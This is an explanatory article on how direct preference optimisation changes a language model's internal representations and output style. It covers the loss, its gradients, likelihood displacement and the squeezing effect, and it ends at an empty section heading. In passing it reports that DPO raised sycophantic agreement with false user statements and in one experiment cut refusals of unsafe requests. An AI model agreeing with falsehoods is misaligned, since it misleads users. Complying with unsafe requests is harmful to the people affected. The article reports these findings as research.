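# How direct preference optimisation changes a language model's internal representations and style

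## What is direct preference optimisation, and what counts as drift?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has preferred. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI used for the first ChatGPT. Few notable models used DPO in its first months. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says this changed in autumn 2023, when developers found that DPO needed a lower learning rate than they had been using. Many open models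 have gone through a DPO stage since.

How DPO works is easier to explain than what it does to a model. The influential superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues named in 2023, holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from its first, longest phase of training, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong, and points to base models that learn long chains of reasoning from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. That evidence concerns later training in general, so it doesn't settle whether DPO changes more than a model's style. Answering that requires examining both the text a model writes and the numbers inside it.

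### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program generates text by drawing one token from that distribution, appending it to the text and running the model again. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability, which DPO works on, is the sum of their log-probabilities.

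The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical model, and each layer computes a new vector for every position in the text. These new vectors are called hidden states. Through a mechanism called attention, each position can use information from earlier positions but not later ones. The hidden state for "bank" in a sentence about rivers therefore differs from the one in a sentence about loans, although both started as the same vector.

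Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the output matrix (or unembedding matrix) turns the final hidden state into one score per vocabulary token. Each token has its own row in the matrix, and its score measures how far the hidden state points along that row. A last step converts the scores into probabilities. Only the final hidden state at the last position directly affects the choice of the next token, so a change anywhere else in the network affects the text only if later computation uses it.

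### The usual order of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, which produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes a base model as continuing the user's text rather than answering it. In Lambert's example, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

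Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the data now consist of prompts with good responses, which it learns to reproduce token by token. Preference tuning, by RLHF or DPO, comes next. Unlike SFT, it works on whole responses and includes bad ones, so the model also gets evidence about what to avoid. Some developers add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a rule or program gives the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced RLVR, in which the model is rewarded only when a checker confirms the response, for instance when the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

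Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most useful current example because its developers publish the data and a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained in two shorter phases on selected text. The developers used it to build a "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning, and an "Instruct" model, which answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. The DPO stage used far less data than pretraining. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which studies 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints at the 7-billion-parameter size, reports about 200,000 preference pairs for Think and 260,000 for Instruct.

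This order is common but not required. Ettinger and colleagues also released "RL-Zero" models, which go straight from the base model to RLVR. *Thomson* (2026) reports that a separate SFT stage quickly eroded general ability in its setting, so the model went through two successive DPO stages instead, with some supervised training mixed in where a task needed it. Any finding about DPO therefore describes its effect on a particular starting model.

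### From RLHF to the DPO loss

RLHF starts from an SFT model. The model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score any response. It is often a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit the scores to people's choices using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. In this model, the probability that people prefer one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred.

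Next, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which clips each update so that the model cannot move far from the version that wrote the responses. PPO also needs a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Training therefore uses four large networks: the model in training, its frozen reference copy, the reward model and the critic.

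The reference copy is there because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. An optimiser that pursues the score alone will leave that region, and may settle on one high-scoring kind of answer for everything. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over responses the model writes, of the log of the model's probability divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response, $r$ for the reward and $\pi$ for the model, the objective is

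$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues begin from this same objective and ask which model would maximise it. With some rearrangement the objective becomes a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that $\pi$ cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are identical, so that distribution is the answer:

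$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model reweights the reference model's probability for each response according to that response's reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which has far too many terms to compute, so the formula is of little use as it stands.

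The way round this is to read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Now the Bradley–Terry rule needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The troublesome term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. What remains is an expression for the probability of a preference that contains no reward model at all, only the best model and the reference model. The last step puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown best model and picks the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

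$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. The difference inside the large brackets is the margin: how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The reward model and the critic have gone, and so has the need to generate text during training. On paper DPO and RLHF share an optimum, though that equality rests on assumptions that real data and real training runs do not always meet.

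For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues. Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose that after some training the preferred response has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about seven times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.5. The logistic function of 0.5 is about 0.622, so the implied probability that the preferred response wins is now about 62%, and the loss is −log 0.622, or about 0.474. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, because it depends only on the difference between them.

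These log-ratios are sums over tokens, so a model can lower the loss through very small changes in probability at every token or large changes at a few. If the preferred response is 300 tokens long, a log-ratio of +2 means that each token's probability rises by less than 1% on average.

With $\beta = 0.5$, the value the same researchers used for summarisation, the margin of 5 would already bring the loss down to about 0.08 and leave little pressure to increase the margin further. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss reaches a similar level only at a margin of about 25. A smaller $\beta$ thus lets the preference data pull the model further from its reference, as in the RLHF objective. Developers have to choose the value by trial. In one experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues tried settings from 0.05 to 5.

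DPO rewards the model for favouring the preferred response *more than the reference model did*, not for giving it a high probability outright. Rafailov and colleagues also tested a cruder method that raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. This method has no reference model, and it pushes just as hard after the model has ranked a pair correctly. On summarisation, it produced responses that repeated the word "when" to the end.

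DPO was originally meant to use the preferences of human judges, but Lambert reports that most popular DPO datasets are now synthetic. In Olmo 3, many pairs consist of a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked as preferred, and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked as rejected. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct includes 125,000 pairs built by a fixed rule of this sort, 125,000 based on GPT-4.1's judgement, and 10,000 from longer conversations. A large model's response may well differ from a very small one's in accuracy, length, tone and layout at once, and the loss does not identify which of those differences led to the preference.

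### Style and substance

Style here means the features of a response that could change while its claims, answer and stance stay the same. Substance means the claims, answers and stances themselves, together with the abilities behind them. Lambert separates style (tone) from format (lists, headings and emojis), but both count as style here. As a practical test, a feature is style if a careful reader would come away believing the same things from the response rewritten without it.

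Many cases are easy to judge. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists habits that models trained to predict preferences tend to overvalue, including bullet points where prose would be better and technical jargon that the question does not call for. Both could be removed without loss. Other habits are borderline, and those are the ones that preference data often reward.

The most common change is in length. Lambert prints two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?", one from a Tülu 3 model after SFT and one from the same model after DPO. The SFT answer is four paragraphs of prose. The DPO answer is longer, with numbered points, bold headings, a list of applications and a list of challenges. The information is broadly similar, as Lambert says, but the DPO answer adds inverse reinforcement learning and recommendation systems and drops the SFT answer's reference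 to prosthetics. Longer answers make more claims, each of which can be true or false, so anyone comparing the accuracy of two checkpoints has to allow for differences in length. Anyone comparing their style has to check whether the added length is padding or content.

Hedging is harder to classify as style or substance. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "the bridge probably opened in 1932" give the same year but express different degrees of confidence. If a model puts "probably" in front of everything, the word is just style. But if the word appears where the model is more likely to be wrong, it carries information, and training that removes it damages the substance. Preference data may well encourage models to drop such hedges. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of a French government site where the public compares chatbots, warns that voters may favour longer and more confident answers over cautious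 ones when the information is about equally good. This is a possible bias, not a measured effect. Vagueness, also on the list in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, is similarly hard to classify, because a response that covers everything in broad terms both sounds different from a specific one and asserts less.

Whether a model refuses a request is a matter of substance, although refusals also have a recognisable tone. Rafailov and colleagues describe a case where a user asks for the home address of a hotel heir. The dataset's preferred response gives some family background but no address. The DPO model declines outright and tells the user to stop. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the refusal. The content of the response has changed, but the text alone cannot show whether what the model could have said has also changed, because a model that withholds a fact and a model that lacks it may write the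 same sentence.

Flattery can be style or substance. "What a great question" is style, but telling a user that a false statement is correct is substance, however warm the wording, because it changes the model's stance. Treating all flattery as style would miss that change. The same study that counted Olmo 3's preference pairs found that the rate of such false agreement in the 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled after DPO and stayed elevated through RLVR.

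### Drift in weights, in hidden states and in text

Drift is measured change relative to an earlier checkpoint. The word covers three different measurements, and they need not agree.

Drift in weights is the difference between the numbers that make up the two networks. It is simple to compute and requires no text, but it is a poor guide to behaviour because a large change to weights that rarely matter may leave the responses as they were, and a small change to more important weights may alter every response.

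To measure drift in hidden states, a researcher runs the same text through both checkpoints and compares the vectors for the same token at the same layer. The text must be the same because, if each checkpoint processed its own response, the vectors would differ simply because the words did. To measure drift in text, the researcher gives both checkpoints the same prompts, has each write its own responses, and compares features such as length, layout or hedging over enough responses to average out the randomness of sampling.

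Hidden states can move without affecting the text if they move in directions that neither the later layers nor the output matrix respond to. But when "Sure" and "Sorry" are almost equally probable as the first word of a response, a slight shift in the hidden states can replace "Sure" with "Sorry", and the rest of the response changes to match.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows that a model's hidden states can contain information that its answers don't use. The study asked six open base models and their later versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a property in the hidden states, separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and later training made the answers less discriminating on average. Later training had the opposite effect on a second task, judging whether negated statements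 were true. Probes could detect the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly until later training corrected them. In both tasks, the information was present before and after later training, which mostly changed whether the answers used it. In the two models with a checkpoint from each stage, the change on the authorship task came during SFT, so the study provides no evidence about DPO's own effect. It does show that a worse answer does not necessarily mean the model has lost the knowledge.

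All three measurements also depend on the checkpoint used as the baseline. Comparing a finished model with its base model mixes the effects of every training stage between them. For DPO, the natural baseline is the checkpoint just before it, usually the SFT model, which is normally also the reference model. Even this baseline does not fully isolate DPO, because a stage's effect may depend on the stages before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this problem by training each model along five routes: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or by reinforcement learning, and SFT followed by both in either order. Few published models allow such a comparison. Olmo 3 Instruct has open checkpoints, but its SFT stage started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. Its distance from the base therefore includes the effects of training on written-out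 reasoning, even though its answers no longer include such reasoning.

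## What does the DPO loss push on inside the model?

The DPO loss gives some idea of what to expect before anyone measures drift in a trained model. It depends on log-probabilities, which the model computes from its final hidden states and its output matrix. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, so training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. The same calculation for a single hidden state shows where the loss would push that vector if it could move freely. In practice, training changes only the weights, and the hidden states change as a result.

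For one preference pair with margin $m$, the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket sets the gradient's direction, and the factor in front scales it. The reference model affects only the scale, because its log-probabilities are constants with zero gradient. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ starts at 0.5, falls to about 0.38 at the margin of 5 in the earlier example, and reaches about 0.08 at a margin of 25. Pairs the model already separates well therefore have little further influence.

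### Two candidate tokens after the same prefix

Suppose that each response is a single token, "Sure" for the preferred one and "Sorry" for the rejected one. Both follow the same prompt, so the model computes both probabilities from the same final hidden state $h$. The score of a token $y$ is the inner product of $h$ with that token's row of the output matrix, $e_y$. Its log-probability is this score minus $\log Z$, where $Z$ adds up the exponentiated scores of the whole vocabulary. Since $Z$ is the same for both tokens, it disappears when one log-probability is subtracted from the other:

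$$\log\pi(\text{Sure}\mid x)-\log\pi(\text{Sorry}\mid x)=\langle h,\;e_{\text{Sure}}-e_{\text{Sorry}}\rangle$$

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) derive in *MetaSteer* that the DPO gradient with respect to $h$ lies along the fixed vector $v=e_{\text{Sure}}-e_{\text{Sorry}}$, so training pushes $h$ towards "Sure" and away from "Sorry". For these two tokens, the direction is the same after every prompt and only the strength of the push varies. SFT on "Sure" alone instead pushes $h$ towards $e_{\text{Sure}}$ and away from the average of all output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities, and that average changes with the prompt.

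The result is narrower than it looks. A pair such as "1932" and "1923" has a different $v$ from "Sure" and "Sorry", so, as Jafari and colleagues point out, the identity does not imply a common direction once the candidate tokens vary. (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, apply it to whole completions and argue that DPO amounts to adding one steering vector, which needs evidence beyond this algebra.)

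The formula also covers only the last layer. The push on an earlier layer is $v$ multiplied by a matrix that describes how the final hidden state responds to changes at that layer, and this matrix depends on the prompt. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) includes such a matrix in its proof that one step of preference learning, applied directly to the hidden states, is equivalent to steering. Real training instead changes weights that every position and prompt share, so a step that moves one hidden state as intended also moves many others.

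### Whole responses

If the preferred response is "Sure, here is the recipe" and the rejected one is "Sorry, I can't share that", the first words still follow the same prompt. The next tokens follow different contexts, one ending in "Sure" and the other in "Sorry". The model computes their probabilities from two different hidden states, so the normalisers differ and don't cancel. Jafari and colleagues therefore limit the identity to the position where the responses first diverge.

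Any opening words that the two responses share contribute nothing, because the same token in the same context has the same gradient in both terms of the bracket, and the two cancel. At the first token that differs, the push lies along $v$. After that, each hidden state in the preferred response is pushed towards its next token, as in ordinary SFT, and each hidden state in the rejected response is pushed away from its next token. If two 300-token responses differ from the first token, the push along $v$ therefore describes only the first of the 300 positions.

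### What cancels and what adds up

The subtraction in the bracket largely cancels weight changes that would raise the probability of both responses. These changes overlap considerably because the responses are usually in the same language, on the same topic and in much the same vocabulary. If both responses are about bridges, for example, a change that makes fluent English about bridges more likely raises both log-probabilities and has little effect on their difference. After the responses diverge, the cancellation is only approximate because the same word has similar but unequal gradients in different contexts.

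The differences between the two responses in each pair then add up over the dataset. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) approximate training as linear by treating the gradients as fixed at their starting values. Under this approximation, the total change in the weights is a weighted sum of one vector per pair, the "gradient feature" $\Phi_i=\beta\,[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)]$. For example, in a dataset of 1,000 pairs, every preferred response might correct a different fact, and 800 might also use a numbered list where the rejected response has none. The corrections push the weights in many different directions, but the 800 lists push them in roughly the same direction, so the lists may well dominate the sum.

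DPO reinforces differences between preferred and rejected responses that recur across pairs, whether they concern format or substance. If the preferred responses were more accurate because they regularly checked a calculation before answering, training would reinforce that habit too. The Olmo 3 pairs were built from a large and a small Qwen model, so training on them can reinforce any consistent difference between the two.

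Sasaki and Sato also measured how much of the gradient remains after the subtraction. They computed a representative gradient feature for five models, using 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with AI ratings. For SFT, they used the gradient of the preferred response alone. The table shows the share of entries near zero.

| Model | Parameters | DPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
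| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 91.3% | 3.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 94.8% | 4.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 90.9% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 92.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 9 billion | 92.1% | 13.6% |

The contrast is large and holds at every model size, but its exact extent is uncertain. The paper shows one vector per model and does not define "near zero". It also multiplies the DPO vector by $\beta$ but not the SFT vector, so a common cutoff would count some DPO entries as near zero only because $\beta$ is small. The explanation also relies on overlap between the two responses, and Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the effect may weaken or vanish without it.

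A second measurement in the same paper avoids the problem of scale. It compares the 1% of weights with the largest average gradient on one preference dataset with the top 1% on another. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap between the "helpful" and "harmless" halves of an Anthropic dataset was 55% under SFT and 19% under DPO. Between the helpful half and UltraFeedback, it was 68% under SFT and 25% under DPO. This fits the cancellation account, because two collections of English answers have a lot in common, and SFT responds to all of it while DPO subtracts much of it.

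The overall change in weights can be dense even if the gradient for each pair is sparse. For GPT-2 Small trained on 100 pairs, Sasaki and Sato's theory allows up to 14 pairs to determine the final direction. If each of those pairs had a gradient with about 9% of its entries away from zero, and in different places, together they could change every weight. Even a sparse change in weights can cause a large change in hidden states.

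The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ also makes the pairs' influence increasingly unequal. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the most influential tenth of 1,000 pairs accounted for 12% of the accumulated weight after one pass and 52% after three. The model still fails to separate these pairs. They may include the most instructive examples, but also those where the annotator chose the wrong response.

### How both responses can become less likely

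In the earlier example, log-ratios of −2 and −7 would give the same loss as +2 and −3. The preferred response would then be about a seventh as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a thousandth as probable. Since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, other responses would together have gained the probability these two lost.

DPO can make the preferred responses less likely while still widening the gap between them and the rejected ones. Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 passes, far longer than usual. The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247 after the first pass to −308, while that of the rejected responses fell from −259 to −437. The gap grew from 12 to 129, which is what the loss rewards.

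Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give a formula for a single small step. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. In terms of log-probability, the changes are

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\propto\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\propto g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$$

with the same positive constant in both. The difference between them is $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows or stays put. The preferred response itself becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For instance, let $g_w$ have length 1, $g_l$ length 2, and their inner product be 1.5. The preferred response then changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the rejected one by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. The margin has gained 2 while both have fallen.

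DPO does not always lower the probability of the preferred response. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses the term "gradient entanglement" for the dependence between the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses. It analyses a case where the responses compete for one token position and the model gives several candidate tokens equal probability. The inner product of the two gradients is then negative, so the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended.

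### Similar hidden states and likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". Earlier papers had attributed it to limited model capacity, long responses or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues reproduced it by training on a single prompt with one-word responses, including in models without SFT. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. When "No" was preferred to "Never", the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, averaged over ten runs, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. In Llama-3-8B, preferring "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never".

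The single-token formula helps explain this odd result. Moving $h$ along $v$ changes every token's score by an amount that depends on how far that token's output vector points along $v$. Suppose output vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for how well a word works as a plain answer. Let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" (−1.5, 0) and "Yes" (1, 1). Then $v$, the difference between "No" and "Never", is (0.5, 1). A unit push along it raises the score of "No" by 0.5, lowers "Never" by 0.75 and raises "Yes" by 1.5. Subtracting "Never" removes the negative meaning it shares with "No", and the resulting direction fits "Yes" better than "No".

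For longer responses, Razin and colleagues' analysis treats the hidden states as if training could adjust them directly. It leads to a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the final hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. This is Jian and colleagues' condition for the preferred response becoming less likely, but with summed hidden states instead of gradients. The two conditions are similar because each token's gradient with respect to the output matrix is proportional to its hidden state.

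To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. In every model, the probability of the preferred responses fell further as the score increased, and it rose for the lowest-scoring pairs. Two other measures, the number of edits separating the two texts and the similarity of their last hidden states alone, did not predict the fall. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the preferred one, partly because hidden states of different responses almost always have positive inner products, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. The researchers therefore corrected the score for length when using it to filter data.

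Displacement can change the substance of a model's responses. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal over another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised them, but by less.

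DPO does not normally cause such harm, and it often improves general instruction following. Razin and colleagues infer that displacement in that setting is mostly benign, with probability moving to responses about as good as the preferred one. Still, it is not possible to tell from the dataset alone what a model will learn. Pairs that differ only in how they phrase a refusal look like training in style, but in this experiment they changed whether the models refused.

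### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offered a different explanation, based on the push against the rejected response. Suppose four tokens could come next, with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last. The gradient lowers that token's score and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. After one large step (of size 1, if training could adjust the scores directly), the probabilities are about 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The rejected token lost less than one percentage point, but the leading token gained about ten. Most of that gain came from the second and third tokens, although the training data gave no reason to make them less likely.

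When training pushes down the probability of a rejected token, the probability of the most likely other token rises. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and they prove that both changes occur for a single prediction. They also describe two trends. Other probable tokens tend to gain probability while improbable ones tend to lose it, and the effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated or the rejected token is already unlikely.

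The squeezing effect disappears in the simplest case, where the preferred and rejected tokens compete after the same prefix. The two pushes together raise the preferred token's score, lower the rejected token's score and leave all others unchanged, for the same reason that the normaliser cancelled. Squeezing occurs only at positions where the push against the rejected response acts without the push for the preferred one, as it does after the responses diverge. Shared weights can then carry the effect into other contexts, including those of the preferred response.

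To look for it in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. During training they tracked the probability of the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and other texts, and all of these became less likely. Then, at every position in each preferred response, they picked the token to which the model currently gave the highest probability. The log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. DPO had shifted probability towards the tokens that were already most likely, whether or not they were good, which may explain why long DPO training can lead to repeated phrases.

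If this account is right, DPO should cause more trouble with pre-written pairs than with a model's own responses, because text from elsewhere is more likely to contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability. An unusual remedy would be to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are less unlikely. Before DPO, a model trained this way did slightly worse than an ordinary one, but after four passes of DPO it won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude.

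### Later findings on displacement

Later studies have supported parts of both accounts. Jian and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for 11 × 12 and built pairs from its correct and incorrect answers, leaving out its most probable response. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, but the omitted response also became more probable. DPO can therefore shift probability to a response outside the data even when the preferred ones gain. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute the problem to pairs of similar responses but measure similarity in different ways. It adds that the problem matters for mathematics because few responses are correct, so probability that leaves a correct one is likely to go to a wrong one.

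According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), a significant part of the fall in preferred responses' probability is due to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. A response can thus lose much of its total probability while most of its tokens remain about as likely as before. With a regularisation term aimed at such tokens, preferred responses kept roughly the same probability throughout DPO training.

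*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy" rejected responses, which the model already separates well from preferred ones. The paper finds that the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ often doesn't shrink these responses' gradient enough to make them harmless. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes squeezing to the push against rejected responses, which makes errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply. It proposes a training method that penalises steep curvature.

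These explanations imply conflicting ways to choose training data. Razin and colleagues recommend removing pairs whose two responses are similar, but this could leave a higher proportion of pairs with an improbable rejected response, which cause the most squeezing. The conflict may be mild in practice, though. When Razin and colleagues trained on refusals and non-refusals written by a range of other models, the preferred responses became more likely and refusal rates did not fall, so training on other models' text is evidently not enough on its own to cause displacement.

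Another option is to change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the reference model, each defined by a function of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities. The paper proves that, to resist displacement, this function must not reach its minimum at a ratio below 1, where the response has become less likely. The usual function for the KL penalty, $t\log t$, fails this condition because its minimum is at about 0.37. The proof doesn't show that the condition is sufficient, and it applies to the best possible solution, not the path that training takes. In the paper's experiments on two models and two datasets, a loss built to meet the condition reduced displacement.

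## Does DPO shift every hidden state in the same direction?

The token-level gradient gives a fixed direction only for a single pair of tokens, at the point where two responses first differ. Training could still move hidden states in a common direction if the preferred responses in most response pairs share some feature. Comparing a model's hidden states before and after DPO shows whether this happens. If every hidden state moved by the same amount in the same direction, DPO would be equivalent to a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to hidden states to change behaviour without changing the weights. That would suggest that DPO adjusts the model's behaviour while keeping most of what it had learned.

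### A small offset from many neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a shared shift of this kind when they used DPO to reduce toxic language in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They traced the shift to individual neurons. Each layer has an attention step followed by a block of 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly it activates for a given hidden state, and a value vector, which it multiplies by that activation and adds to the residual stream.

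Some value vectors push the model towards insults and swear words. To find them, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that separated toxic from non-toxic online comments with 94% accuracy, and looked for value vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe. They then trained the model on pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, marking the ordinary continuation as preferred and the toxic one as rejected. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

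DPO hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights that the researchers compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO (1 means that two vectors point the same way). The toxic neurons remained, but they activated less because the hidden states reaching them were different. At layer 19 of 24, the hidden states for different prompts had all shifted in a similar direction, away from the region that activates one of the most toxic neurons.

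This shift came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those vectors moved in the opposite direction to the shift. They still contributed to it because inactive neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations rather than zero, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the change. For example, if 10,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.05 and training moves each of their value vectors by 0.001 against the shift, together they move the hidden state by 0.5 in the direction of the shift.

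Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the weights so close to their starting values. This explanation is uncertain because the DPO loss has no separate penalty for moving away from those values, and the reference model affects only the scale of the gradient. A low learning rate or a short training run could also have kept the weights close, and their training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

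The training data also made a shift in a single direction likely. The researchers produced the toxic continuations with a program that pushed GPT-2's hidden states towards toxicity, as measured by their own probe. The rejected responses therefore came from shifting the hidden states in roughly one direction, and a model could satisfy most of the pairs by shifting its own the opposite way. In ordinary preference data, one response may be better for its accuracy and another for its layout, so a model can't satisfy most pairs with a single shift.

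### Which neurons do the work?

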